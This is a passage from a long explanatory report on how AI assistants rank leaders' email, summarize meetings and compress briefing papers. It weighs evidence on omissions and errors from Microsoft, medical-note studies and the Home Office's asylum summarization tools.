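Job titles, contact lists and frequency of contact are reasonable signals on average, because a chief executive's finance director writes about important things more often than a stranger does, and strangers send a lot of junk. But these signals probably disadvantage junior employees and people outside the organization who have never written before. This is an inference from what the vendors have published, and there seems to be no study that measures the effect in Outlook or Gmail.

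A junior engineer who has never emailed the chief executive is unlikely to start with something trivial, because she knows she is going over several people's heads. Her previous silence should make the email more interesting, but an assistant that counts past contact would rank it lower. The low ranking could also perpetuate itself, because if the chief executive doesn't see and answer the first email, the engineer will still have no history of correspondence when she sends a second.

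Lucca's results give some indirect support. When his assistant had at least one other labelled email from the same address, it could copy the sender's relationship to him (client, supplier, family and so on) from that email and be right 98.6% of the time. For 37% of the emails, it had no other labelled email to copy from. The best language model he tried used only the text of each message and got the relationship right for only 60% of all the emails. Lucca concludes that the assistant should ask about new senders instead of guessing. He did not test whether emails from new senders went unanswered more often.

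Language models may also reduce the problem because they can rank messages by content. Older filters relied heavily on the sender, but a model can rank an email from an unknown address highly because it reports a cracked bearing. The benefit depends on how much weight the assistant gives to the sender and to the content. Anyone with a few test accounts could learn a good deal about that weighting by sending the same warning under different job titles.

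The marketing for these tools doesn't suggest that vendors' admirers object to ranking messages by the sender's seniority. To illustrate Daily Brief, a column in Mint imagines a human resources manager with 200 emails. Gemini puts one from a department head first, but the column doesn't mention what that email is about.

A recipient's rank might also affect how their email is prioritized. In *Argo*, Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2026), researchers at Microsoft and the University of Chicago, describe a system they designed to label office email by importance. Their main concern is cost. They estimate that labelling email with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at current worldwide volumes would cost $5 billion to $10 billion a month, so the system uses much cheaper models wherever those give similar labels. When overloaded, it can switch some groups of employees to a cheaper model or make them wait,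 according to their level in the organization. A chief executive would presumably keep the best model, but if her assistant screens her mail from a more junior account, the cheaper labels could still determine what reaches her.

### How accurate is the ranking?

No one seems to have published an independent test of how accurately Outlook, AI Inbox or Daily Brief ranks mail. Microsoft quotes its own product managers praising the Outlook feature, and one says it "tells me what's important and why". Practical 365 describes how the feature behaved in Redmond's mailbox but gives no error rate.

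Research on similar systems mostly doesn't measure how well they judge which messages matter. The triage task in *EmailBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that handle office email, has the agent create folders such as "Action Required" and move all high-importance emails there. A good score shows that an agent can follow filing instructions, but is little evidence that it can recognize an important email. Ray and colleagues used mail closer to what leaders receive, from the archives of Enron's senior managers, Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and the government scientist Anthony Fauci during the pandemic. But they treated GPT-4.1's answers as correct, so the near-perfect quality they report means that cheaper models agreed with GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 overlooked an email that Clinton needed to see, a cheaper model that also overlooked it would be marked correct.

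Lucca did use a human reader's judgment, but his judgment about which emails needed a reply proved to be personal. Two people labelled 60 of the emails without seeing his answers, and they largely agreed with him about each message's type. On whether an email needed a reply, their agreement with him was 0.15 and 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because outsiders could not reliably tell which emails he had to answer, a vendor that hires people to grade its ranking may be measuring the wrong thing. Only the leader, or someone who knows her work well, can supply the right answers.

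He also found that living with a ranking is a poor way to judge it. The labels that his assistant had been displaying, most of them from keyword rules, were right about the type of message 28% of the time, when always guessing the most common type would have scored 57%. He noticed only when he counted. (He had chosen the sample partly by those labels, so 28% isn't the everyday rate.)

*Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) ranks patients' messages to their doctors by urgency, and notes that a message of low urgency can stay at the bottom of the list as more urgent ones keep arriving. It proposes counting time spent in the inbox towards a message's rank, since some health systems require an answer to every message within 72 hours, a deadline that most of a chief executive's mail doesn't have.

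### Time saved on email

The evidence that these tools save time is much better. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms ran an experiment with 7,137 workers, giving a random half access to Copilot. The workers had been spending nearly 12 hours a week on email. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found that access to Copilot cut this by an average of 1.3 hours across everyone who had it, including those who hardly used it. For workers who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31%. These regular users also gained almost four hours a week of working time in email-free stretches of at least half an hour.

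Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, but the random assignment and the size of the experiment make the result hard to dismiss. It is less clear how far the result applies to leaders or to ranking messages, because the participants came from many occupations and the experiment ended before Prioritize my inbox existed. Copilot could already summarize threads, draft replies and flag emails that needed an answer, and the study does not show how much each feature contributed.

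The researchers looked for signs that people were saving time by neglecting things. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), found that Copilot users replied to as many conversations as their colleagues did, and somewhat faster. That rules out the simplest kind of neglect, which is replying to fewer conversations. But the researchers could not see the content of any email, and someone could miss a message from a regulator while still answering their usual 14 conversations a week.

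The savings are large enough to justify some mistakes. For a regular user who gains 3.6 hours (216 minutes) a week, missing a message that loses her 1,000 minutes would cancel less than five weeks of savings. An assistant that causes a leader to miss one such message a year still saves her many hours, but if it causes one a month, it saves her roughly nothing.

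## What happens between a meeting and its summary?

The transport minister's only record of the bridge inspection meeting is her AI assistant's half-page summary. The software produced it in several steps, any of which could have lost something she needed. Almost nobody has measured these losses in leaders' own meetings. The best evidence comes from medicine, with some more from councils, a university and older research on meeting transcripts.

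### From speech to transcript

The software can summarize only what it records, and some groups switch it off for sensitive business. The University of Cambridge, which is trying out AI minutes for some of its committees, does not use AI to record highly confidential discussions, according to ai@cam's *How AI is helping reduce the burden of committee administration* (2026). This is sensible, but someone who reads only the AI summary will learn nothing about those discussions. Recording can also change what people say. MinterEllison's *AICD and Governance Institute*, a law firm's article on AI minute-taking in Australian boardrooms, identifies a risk that directors will speak less freely when they know software is making a transcript. If the bridge engineer keeps a doubt to herself for that reason, it will not appear in the transcript or the summary.

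Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. It makes more mistakes when the microphone is poor, people talk over one another, or speakers use acronyms and company jargon. Even a perfect transcript leaves out tone and gesture. The word "fine" looks the same whether the speaker was pleased or furious, and a long silence after a question may not appear at all.

Next, the software has to work out who said what. In NDX:Try's *Minute*, a demonstration version of the British government's meeting tool, the software separates the voices, but a user has to name the speakers. If the user swaps two names, the summary credits the engineer's objection to the project manager, and the minister may give it less weight because the project manager did not test the bearing. *What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024), a study of meeting summaries and how researchers score them, lists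 crediting a statement to the wrong person as a common error. The task gets harder with more speakers. The staged business meetings in the study's data averaged four, and the parliamentary committees averaged 34.

Transcripts also lack what everyone in the room already knew. If the engineer says "this is Carlow Street again", her colleagues may remember a bridge that had to close, but the transcript gives the model only a street name.

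Some software splits a long transcript into pieces and summarizes each one separately, as Kirstein and colleagues did when they tested GPT-3.5. If an objection and the reply to it fall in different pieces, the summary may not connect them. This is less of a problem now that models can process more text at once. At 150 words a minute, a three-hour meeting comes to 27,000 words, or about 36,000 tokens, which would fit easily in GPT-4o's context window of 128,000 tokens.

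### A template with no place for an objection

The software puts the transcript into a prompt, often with a template, which is a list of headings for the model to fill in. Suppose the minister's office uses a template with two headings, "Decisions" and "Actions", and the bridge meeting ends like this:

| | Speaker | What happens | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Director | "Can we recommend 14 November to the minister?" | Decisions, because of line 9 |
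| 2 | Project manager | "The deck's finished and the barriers are in." | Nowhere |
| 3 | Engineer | "I'm not comfortable with the bearing. We've only tested it twice." | Nowhere |
| 4 | Project manager | "It passed both times." | Nowhere |
| 5 | Engineer | "At three degrees, yes. If we get minus ten in January, then..." | Nowhere |
| 6 | Director | "We've got two minutes left." | Nowhere |
| 7 | Engineer | "I'd want a third test before I put my name to it." | Nowhere |
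| 8 | | Nobody speaks for four seconds. | Nowhere |
| 9 | Director | "OK. Let's go with the fourteenth. Tom, can you book the road markings?" | Decisions and Actions |
| 10 | Project manager | "Yes, by Friday." | Actions |

The minister reads that the team will recommend reopening on 14 November and that Tom will book the road markings by Friday. Both statements are true, and she could trace each to the transcript. The engineer's objection is missing because nobody decided for or against a third test, and nobody was given the job of arranging one. A model that follows its instructions exactly will leave the objection out, because it fits under neither of these two headings.

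The director's "OK" may have meant that he agreed to the third test, or only that he was ending the conversation. A good minute-taker in the room could have asked him which he meant, though many would have written the same two lines.

A third heading for unresolved objections would give the model somewhere to put the engineer's words. The demonstration version of Minute produces discussion points as well as decisions and actions, so it might have kept them. But people don't always use a template for the kind of meeting it was designed for. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* describes a trial of Minute in which some councils used the planning template for other long or complex meetings. The association presents this as creative, and it may have worked well, but headings designed for planning applications may leave out what matters in other meetings.

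The last step is circulation. Some note-taking software can automatically send its summary to the attendees, and Torys (2024), a law firm, warns that this could spread confidential legal advice before anyone has vetted it. Automatic circulation also removes the obvious chance to notice a missing objection before the summary goes out. The engineer would notice if she read the summary, but the minister was not at the meeting and has nothing to compare it with.

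### How often do summaries go wrong?

Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2025), in *What's Wrong?*, made an early attempt to catalogue the errors in meeting summaries. Their dataset, QMSum Mistake, contains 200 summaries of business, academic and parliamentary meetings. Human annotators labelled nine types of error in 169 of them, including hallucination, irrelevance and two kinds of omission. The other 31 were error-free summaries for comparison. The annotators recorded 161 total omissions, where the summary leaves out a key point, and 159 partial omissions, where it mentions the topic but loses the detail.

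These figures are weak evidence about current software, because the language models that wrote the summaries, GPT-3.5 and Phi-3 mini, are old, and some of the other programs were older still. The researchers also limited each summary to 200 tokens, which is so short that any summary would leave out something important. The average summary had 117 words for a meeting of about 9,000, or one word for every 78 spoken.

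ROUGE, a standard score for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. A follow-up paper, *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024), found almost no correlation between ROUGE scores and whether a summary contained an omission, which suggests that developers could have overlooked omissions for years. However, *What's under the hood* had described ROUGE as good at penalizing omissions.

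The most detailed recent count comes from medicine, where software listens to a consultation and drafts the note that the doctor signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put each of 142 consultations through three commercial products and got 565 notes, because one product wrote two notes per consultation. Fifty-seven of the consultations were British recordings with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 came from a public collection of American outpatient encounters, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

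A language model searched every note twelve times for possible errors. It proposed 13,678 and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled their disagreements. The 618 errors that survived were in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. This figure may be unfair to the products, which had no patient records to work from and sometimes invented a patient's name or sex, or the date when symptoms began. Without the invented identities and dates, the figure is 24.8%.

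Clinicians mostly confirmed the surviving errors. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 in one sample, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another. But the researchers had also mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of those to be errors too. Either the models were very strict or clinicians tend to accept whatever someone has flagged.

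The error rate depended heavily on how strict the standard was. Fox and colleagues had one of the models review the candidates from 115 of the notes again, this time keeping anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The "one note in three" figure therefore reflects one demanding standard of proof, and the study is better evidence about the kinds of mistake these products make than about how often they make them.

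Several kinds of error would matter in a boardroom. The software recorded planned tests as already done, and listed a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. It recorded a grandmother's cancer as the patient's mother's. When a patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, one product recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately corrected himself, but two products recorded that the patient had received one. Similarly, if a chief executive says "let's sell the Leeds office, sorry, let's lease it", her minutes could record a decision to sell.

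One product also lost information in much the same way as the bridge template. It repeatedly left out the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient but kept the advice that followed from it. All 53 findings in this group came from that product and occurred with both of its templates, so Fox and colleagues attribute them to the product's note format.

### Why the counts of omissions disagree

Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified errors in this census. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), reports that they made up 54% to 86.3% of errors in three audits by human reviewers. Biro and colleagues found 54% for one product and 83% for another. Anderson and colleagues played 14 simulated consultations to five products and found 76.3%. Kernberg and colleagues found 86.3%, but they prompted ChatGPT-4 with transcripts instead of testing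 a commercial note-taker.

These are shares of errors, so they don't show how many notes had something missing. If a product made only two mistakes in a year and both were omissions, its omission share would be 100%. When Taylor and colleagues had doctors check 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, the doctors reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. The comparable figure in the census is 15.4%, so the two results are much closer than the shares of errors suggest.

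The census probably undercounts omissions because a reviewer can always dismiss a missing fact as unimportant, whereas a wrong dose contradicts the transcript. The models upheld 32.2% of the suspected errors in doses and measurements but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. In a quarter of a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. That may be good enough for a doctor who reads the whole note, but less so for one who looks only under the expected heading.

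Human note-takers leave things out too. The companion paper compared 98 notes written by clinicians with the transcripts of their consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. The British notes averaged nearly 11 each, most commonly facts missing from the note. The researchers used a different method here, so the result does not show that people do worse than software. But it is a reason to compare an AI summary with what a tired official would have written instead of with perfect minutes.

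### What may not carry over to boards and cabinets

Researchers can evaluate medical notes because they have public collections of consultations, and because doctors broadly agree on what a note should contain, such as allergies, medicines, a diagnosis and a plan. Hospitals and regulators also have a reason to look for mistakes, which can injure patients. Cabinets do not release recordings of their meetings for this kind of research, and few boards would want to.

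A board meeting may also be harder to summarize than a medical consultation, which usually has two main speakers. A board may have a dozen, some of whom disagree and prefer not to say so directly. A list of expected facts would not include a finance director's lukewarm support for an acquisition. When ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, they agreed only modestly, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Directors would probably agree even less about whether a colleague's hesitation belonged in the minutes.

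Other differences favor boards. They have agendas and papers from which software can take the right names and figures, so it should be less likely to invent them. A company secretary has usually attended the meeting and can correct the draft. The 31.3% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of board summaries that contain errors, and nobody knows whether the true share is higher or lower.

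### Do people correct the drafts?

Minute, the official tool closest to ministers, has reached their private offices, according to the Incubator for AI's *Building better frontline services*. As prime minister, Keir Starmer used it to transcribe a meeting of the Council of Nations and Regions, where the prime minister meets the leaders of the devolved governments and England's mayors. This evidence does not show which ministers read the summaries.

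The published evaluations of Minute are mostly about time saved. In early tests in central government, it cut the work of writing up a one-hour meeting by an hour. A minister gave Parliament this figure in a June 2025 written answer, *Electronic Government* (Vallance, 2025). The incubator repeats it in *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries* and describes the full analysis as "forthcoming", but that analysis does not seem to have appeared.

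The later trial in 22 councils had more than 400 users. Some said that Minute halved the time they spent taking notes, and councils gave it an average of 8.5 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it. The time savings are probably real, but the Local Government Association gives no count of errors or omissions in the drafts. Many of the councils wrote their own evaluations, which may include one.

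Cambridge's trial covers ten committees and compares Microsoft Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT. Jackie Hall, one of the two administrators running it, says the draft minutes are "about 80% of the way there". That figure is her impression rather than a measurement, and it doesn't distinguish minor faults, such as punctuation, from serious ones, such as a missing objection. Experienced staff edit the drafts. The project will track time saved and collect opinions from secretaries, chairs and subject experts, but ai@cam does not mention any plan to count errors. If the tools halve the time it takes to produce minutes, they would save around 25 working days a year, which is modest but useful.

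Nearly every organization that uses these tools says a person checks the draft. West Berkshire Council, which took part in the Minute trial, says its officers create its published minutes with help from the software. The government is now adapting Minute into a tool for councils called Local Transcribe. The team plans to require an officer to review any AI-generated text before it enters a case record, and to run continuous automated tests of accuracy, summary quality and bias, according to MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026). Automated tests may not catch omissions, which models are poor at detecting.

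A rule that someone must review a draft does not show how carefully they do it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities who had used AI transcription. The social workers accepted full responsibility for the output, but Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that their views on how much checking it needed varied significantly. The institute also found that local authorities focused on efficiency when evaluating the tools. In medicine, Fox and colleagues did not measure how many errors doctors catch before signing.

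Organizations could begin to fill this gap with little effort by comparing AI drafts with the versions people approve. If officials regularly restored objections, that would be good evidence that they read critically. If they changed almost nothing, either the drafts were excellent or nobody was reading them closely, and someone would have to check the recordings to find out which.

### When the summary becomes the record

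One meeting can leave behind a recording, a transcript, an AI summary and approved minutes. These can differ in language, attribution and tone, as the law firm White & Case points out in *When every word is recorded*, and people may later dispute which of them is authoritative. In everyday work, few people will open a 9,000-word transcript when they have a half-page version.

The longer versions may also have been deleted. Cambridge deletes its recordings once staff have finalized the notes, which protects committee members who spoke frankly but makes it harder to settle disputes about what they said. Months or years later, the AI-generated record may be the only one and therefore difficult to disprove, according to A&O Shearman's *AI transcription opportunities risks and mitigants*.

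The summary helps someone who only needs to know the date the bridge team agreed on, if nobody would otherwise have taken minutes. But an official who finds no record of a meeting will probably phone somebody who was there, and might hear about the bearing. He has no obvious reason to call if he already has a tidy list of decisions and actions.

The minister has to decide about the bridge at ten. If her assistant writes the brief from the meeting summary instead of the transcript, she will see the recommendation for 14 November but not the engineer's request for a third test. If the bearing failed in January, investigators who relied on the same summary would conclude that nobody at the meeting had asked for another test.

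## How is a briefing generated, and what does it lose?

The transport minister will read two pages about the bridge instead of 300. An assistant can take several steps to produce them, and each step can lose something she needs. No minister's office seems to have published an error count for its AI-written briefs. The best evidence comes from Britain's Home Office, where the readers are caseworkers who decide asylum claims, and from research on summaries of scientific papers.

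### From 300 pages to two

Somebody first chooses the documents for the assistant to summarize. The minister's private secretary gives it a folder of engineering reports, legal advice and letters. If the contractor never sent its certificate for the bearing, no later step can recover it.

If the folder is too long for the model, or too expensive to process in full, the software retrieves only some of its passages. Commonly, the software splits the documents into passages, and a second, smaller model turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the request in the same way and gives the language model the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's. At 300 words a passage, the minister's 120,000 words make 400 passages. If the software picks the closest 20, the model writes the brief from 6,000 words,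 a twentieth of the folder.

The model then compresses those 6,000 words into about 800, usually following a template such as background, options and recommendation. British immigration judges are officially allowed to use Microsoft Copilot in a similar way, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. Copilot can list the disputed issues and use the list to fill in a template for the decision, but the judges are not allowed to use it for analysis. A list of disputed issues is a sensible way to organize a hearing, but it leaves out any fact that neither side raised.

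An official reviews the draft and may correct it, but can restore a missing fact only by already knowing it or going back to the documents. Someone higher up may then shorten the brief again, for example to four lines in a weekly note.

### Losing a passage at retrieval or at compression

Suppose the private secretary asks, "Is the bridge ready to reopen on 14 November?" Passages about finished work and opening dates will match the question closely. An appendix headed "Bearing 7: low-temperature results" may rank 35th out of 400, too low to be passed to the model, which is a loss at retrieval. If the appendix ranks 12th, the model receives it but may still leave it out of the brief, which is a loss at compression.

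The minister sees the same two pages whether the software failed to retrieve the appendix or the model left it out, but the remedies differ. Telling the model to include every safety concern cannot help if the appendix never reached it. The private secretary would have to ask a broader question, or the software would have to retrieve more passages. If the model did receive the appendix, a better instruction or a longer brief might be enough. An engineer can tell which happened if the software records the passages it retrieves.

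One Home Office tool probably loses information mainly when it compresses text, while another can lose it both when selecting passages and when compressing them. The first, the Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS), summarizes the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. At 400 words a page, 50 pages come to about 27,000 tokens. Both tools use GPT-4o, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. A transcript of that length would fit easily in GPT-4o's context window, so ACS should not need to select passages.

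The Asylum Policy Search tool (APS) answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in an applicant's country by finding official notes and summarizing them. It could miss the relevant note or leave a relevant sentence out of the summary. As a safeguard, the Home Office requires caseworkers to open the full note before relying on it.

### What three layers do to the facts

Suppose a brief passes through three layers: the assistant's draft, an official's shorter version, and a note for the minister. Each layer keeps 90% of the facts that matter. Of 100 such facts, 90 survive the first layer, 81 the second and about 73 the third:

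0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9³ = 0.729.

If the minister's decision depends on three of those facts, the chance that she sees all three is 0.729³, or 39%.

This assumes that the losses are independent, so that a fact that has survived one layer is no more likely than any other to survive the next. Suppose instead that someone tests each layer separately on all 100 facts, and each keeps 90. If all three layers would drop the same ten facts, 90 survive. If each would drop a different ten, only 70 do. Depending on how the losses overlap, the total can therefore be anywhere from 70% to 90%. (If each layer keeps 90% of whatever actually reaches it, the total is 73% regardless.)

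When every layer tends to drop the same kinds of fact, more facts survive in total, but the minister can still end up worse informed. Suppose 80 of the 100 facts are plain findings, such as the date the deck was finished, and the other 20 are caveats. Each layer, tested separately, keeps 98% of the findings but only 58% of the caveats, an average of 90%. After three layers, about 75 findings and four caveats survive. That total of 79 is higher than the 73 that would survive if each layer kept 90% of both kinds, but the minister has lost 16 of the 20 caveats.

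A layer can also restore facts. If a reviewer who knows the bridge well restores half of the 27 facts missing in the independent case, the total rises from 73% to about 86%. He is most useful if he knows the caveats, since the layers before him have probably dropped them.

### Do models drop caveats more often than other facts?

When language models summarize scientific research, they often make broader claims than the original text supports. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) looked for such claims in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, comparing 4,900 summaries written by ten models with the original texts. A model could broaden a claim by leaving out whom the researchers had studied, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, if a paper reports that a drug reduced pain in 60 patients,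 "the drug reduces pain" is too broad.

DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in models' summaries as in summaries written by people. The models' rate was higher by a smaller factor than their odds. If people had overgeneralized in 20% of their summaries, for example, the models would have done so in about 55%, or less than three times as often.

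Models were nearly twice as likely to overgeneralize when the prompt told them to avoid inaccuracies as when it only asked for a summary. A private secretary who adds "be accurate" to a request may therefore get a brief that overgeneralizes more. A more specific instruction, such as to keep every sample size and test condition, might work better, but this experiment doesn't show that it would.

The newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones. But the newest came out in early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for models released in 2026. The results are still relevant to the Home Office because its tools run on GPT-4o, although an asylum interview is very different from a scientific paper.

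### The Home Office's pilot

The Home Office tested ACS in two of its decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. In May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 did not. In September and October, 45 had it and 15 did not. The caseworkers recorded their own work on 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports the results and does not mention random assignment.

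Caseworkers using the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. This implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Users said the summary reminded them of a case and explained the basis of the claim. Some saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript its statements came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

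Technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The Home Office does not say how many of the 9% were inaccurate and how many were incomplete.

Of the users who received the remaining summaries, 23% said they were not fully confident in the information. Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase answered the survey this figure appears to come from, so 23% would be about six people. Only 42% of those who answered, or about 11 people, thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. Six more people answered a second survey, but the Home Office excluded their answers because the response rate was low.

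Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by the news site Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it gave them incorrect information. The published evaluation does not include that figure.

Later accounts have sometimes treated the 23% as an error rate. In April 2026, an MP asked about the error rates of asylum tools, and Alex Norris, then a Home Office minister, gave both the 9% and the 23% under that heading in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026). But the 23% measures users' confidence, and users can misjudge the quality of a summary. The two figures also cannot be added together, because the users had not seen what the specialists removed.

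### Did the summaries affect decisions?

The Home Office concluded that ACS had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. The department's quality reviewers checked a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld a similar proportion in each. They attributed none of the problems they found to the tool.

This evidence is useful, but it has two limits. The first is sample size. The evaluation does not report how many decisions the reviewers checked. Even if they had checked all 429 logged cases and upheld 85% in each group (a figure assumed here for illustration), the tool could still have raised or lowered the true rate by about eight percentage points. The pilot could have ruled out a large decline, but probably not a modest one.

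The second limit, which matters more for what happened next, is that every summary in the pilot had passed a specialist's check, so the pilot measured the effect of the model and the specialists together. The Home Office has not shown that decisions would be just as good if caseworkers also received the 9% of summaries that failed the check.

Caseworkers told the Home Office that the summaries had not influenced their decisions. They may have been right, but people can't easily tell whether a summary has influenced them. If a summary leaves out a threat that the applicant described on page 38 of the transcript, a caseworker who also overlooks it in the transcript will not feel that the summary has influenced him.

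### Reading the transcript as well

The Home Office's main defence is that caseworkers still read everything. The day after ACS became operational on 27 April 2026, Norris told Parliament in another answer titled *Asylum* (Norris, 2026) that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they do, they will see anything the summary omits, so an omission should do little harm.

In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Sam Illingworth (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, points out that the 23 minutes were time spent on the transcript, and argues that the tool saves time only insofar as its summary replaces the transcript. This slightly overstates the case, because someone who already knows the outline of a claim can read 50 pages faster without skipping any, and a caseworker who returns to a file after some weeks may not need to reread it from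 the start. The evaluation measured how long the review took but did not show how much of the transcript people read, so it cannot show whether they read faster or read less.

Caseworkers can also read the transcript without checking the summary against it. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by a campaigner at Open Rights Group and a researcher at SOAS University of London, says they have no duty to check. A caseworker who reads the summary first may then read the transcript looking for confirmation of it. The Home Office could easily test this effect by having some caseworkers read the summary only after the transcript.

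### 45 failures in 203 checks

After the rollout, Home Office specialists checked a sample of summaries instead of reading every one in advance. Between April and July 2026 they checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Illingworth does not say what happened to the other 19. The figures come from the Home Office's response to a freedom of information request, which Illingworth links to, and Open Rights Group used them in its October report.

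In September the Home Office explained what "failed" meant, in a reply that Illingworth quotes. A summary fails if the specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it two or less for consistency with the interview. They also score it on four other criteria. One is relevance, which measures whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail.

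Suppose an applicant says on page 38 of her transcript that police came to her sister's house last month looking for her. The summary describes her religion, journey and first arrest correctly but omits the visit. It would probably score well for consistency because everything in it is true. A specialist could fail it as useless for orientation, but might equally decide that it gives a fair idea of the case. The 22% therefore doesn't reliably show how many summaries omitted something important.

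Summaries that fail or that someone flags go to a second review. The specialists had reviewed 56 of these and failed 30. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the campaign group's calculation that those 30 are 15% of the 203. If the 56 included all 45 of the original failures, the second review reversed at least 15 of them. Deciding whether a summary is good enough evidently takes a lot of judgment.

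Open Rights Group compares both figures with the pilot's 9% and concludes that the error rate has risen. It may have, but the two checks used different standards. Specialists in the pilot removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information, while in live use they check for usefulness and consistency. It's also unclear how they chose the 203. If they picked cases that looked difficult, the rate for all summaries could be well below 22%.

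The group also complains that the Home Office checked only about 0.3% of the summaries. That figure uses an estimate of 70,000 cases in four months, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The small percentage is not a serious problem for measuring the failure rate, since a random sample of 203 would give the rate to within about six percentage points, whether there were 7,000 summaries or 70,000. But checking so few is a serious risk to applicants because, unlike in the pilot, nearly every faulty summary reaches a caseworker without a specialist having seen it.

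According to Illingworth, the inbox where caseworkers can report bad summaries received seven reports in four months. If the failure rate was anything like the sample's, there should have been far more. Either caseworkers are not noticing the faults or they are not bothering to report them.

APS now gets less scrutiny than ACS. According to Electronic Immigration Network, Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, confirmed in August that the Home Office had stopped testing APS.

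The time savings are also hard to see in the Home Office's overall results. Open Rights Group found that the average number of first decisions a month since April was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Changes in staffing or policy could easily explain this, so it does not show that ACS slows anyone down. But 23 minutes is a small part of a process in which applicants wait far longer for other reasons.

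### A prompt that nobody outside has seen

The Home Office has refused to disclose the prompt that instructs ACS what to include in a summary, according to Alsherif and Deen. The prompt could be sensible, but instructions to list everything the applicant fears would give the caseworker a different first impression of the same interview than instructions to list contradictions in her account. Without the prompt, outsiders who find a fact missing cannot tell whether the model left it out because of its instructions or despite them.

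Illingworth wrote his own version of the prompt and ran it a hundred times. This can show how much summaries of one interview vary, but not what the Home Office asked for.

The Home Office has also withheld other material about the pilots. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces freedom of information law, allowed this in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026), accepting exemptions for government policymaking and for information supplied in confidence. That request was about the evaluation of the pilots, so the ruling does not settle whether the Home Office must release the prompt.

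More evidence may come. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations, and the official inspector of borders and immigration has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). He told WIRED he could not confirm which topics he was considering. Last year he found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools "were varied".

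### An invented football match

Official papers have contained fabrications as well as omissions. In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had given the group an intelligence report that referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told members of parliament that the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, saying that the mistake came from someone using Microsoft Copilot.

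The error got into the report while the police were gathering material, before anyone had summarized anything. Every later reader treated the match as a fact. The match was only one item in the case for the ban, so the group might have made the same decision without it.

Any of the officials who handled the report could have discovered the error in a minute by looking up West Ham's past results.

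## Who decides what is surfaced and what is left out?

Suppose a transport minister learns that her brief left out two test results on a bearing. Her private secretary may have written a template with no heading for safety, or an administrator may have blocked the assistant from opening the engineers' folder. Or her department may have made no such choice, and the model treated the results as a minor detail.

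An assistant's configuration, meaning its rules, prompts, defaults, permissions and learned signals, determines what it surfaces. Different people set different parts of the configuration, and most of them never meet the minister who reads the output. Leaders' offices have not published their settings, so the evidence here comes mainly from descriptions of the tools by vendors, governments and technical writers.

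### From the developer to the leader

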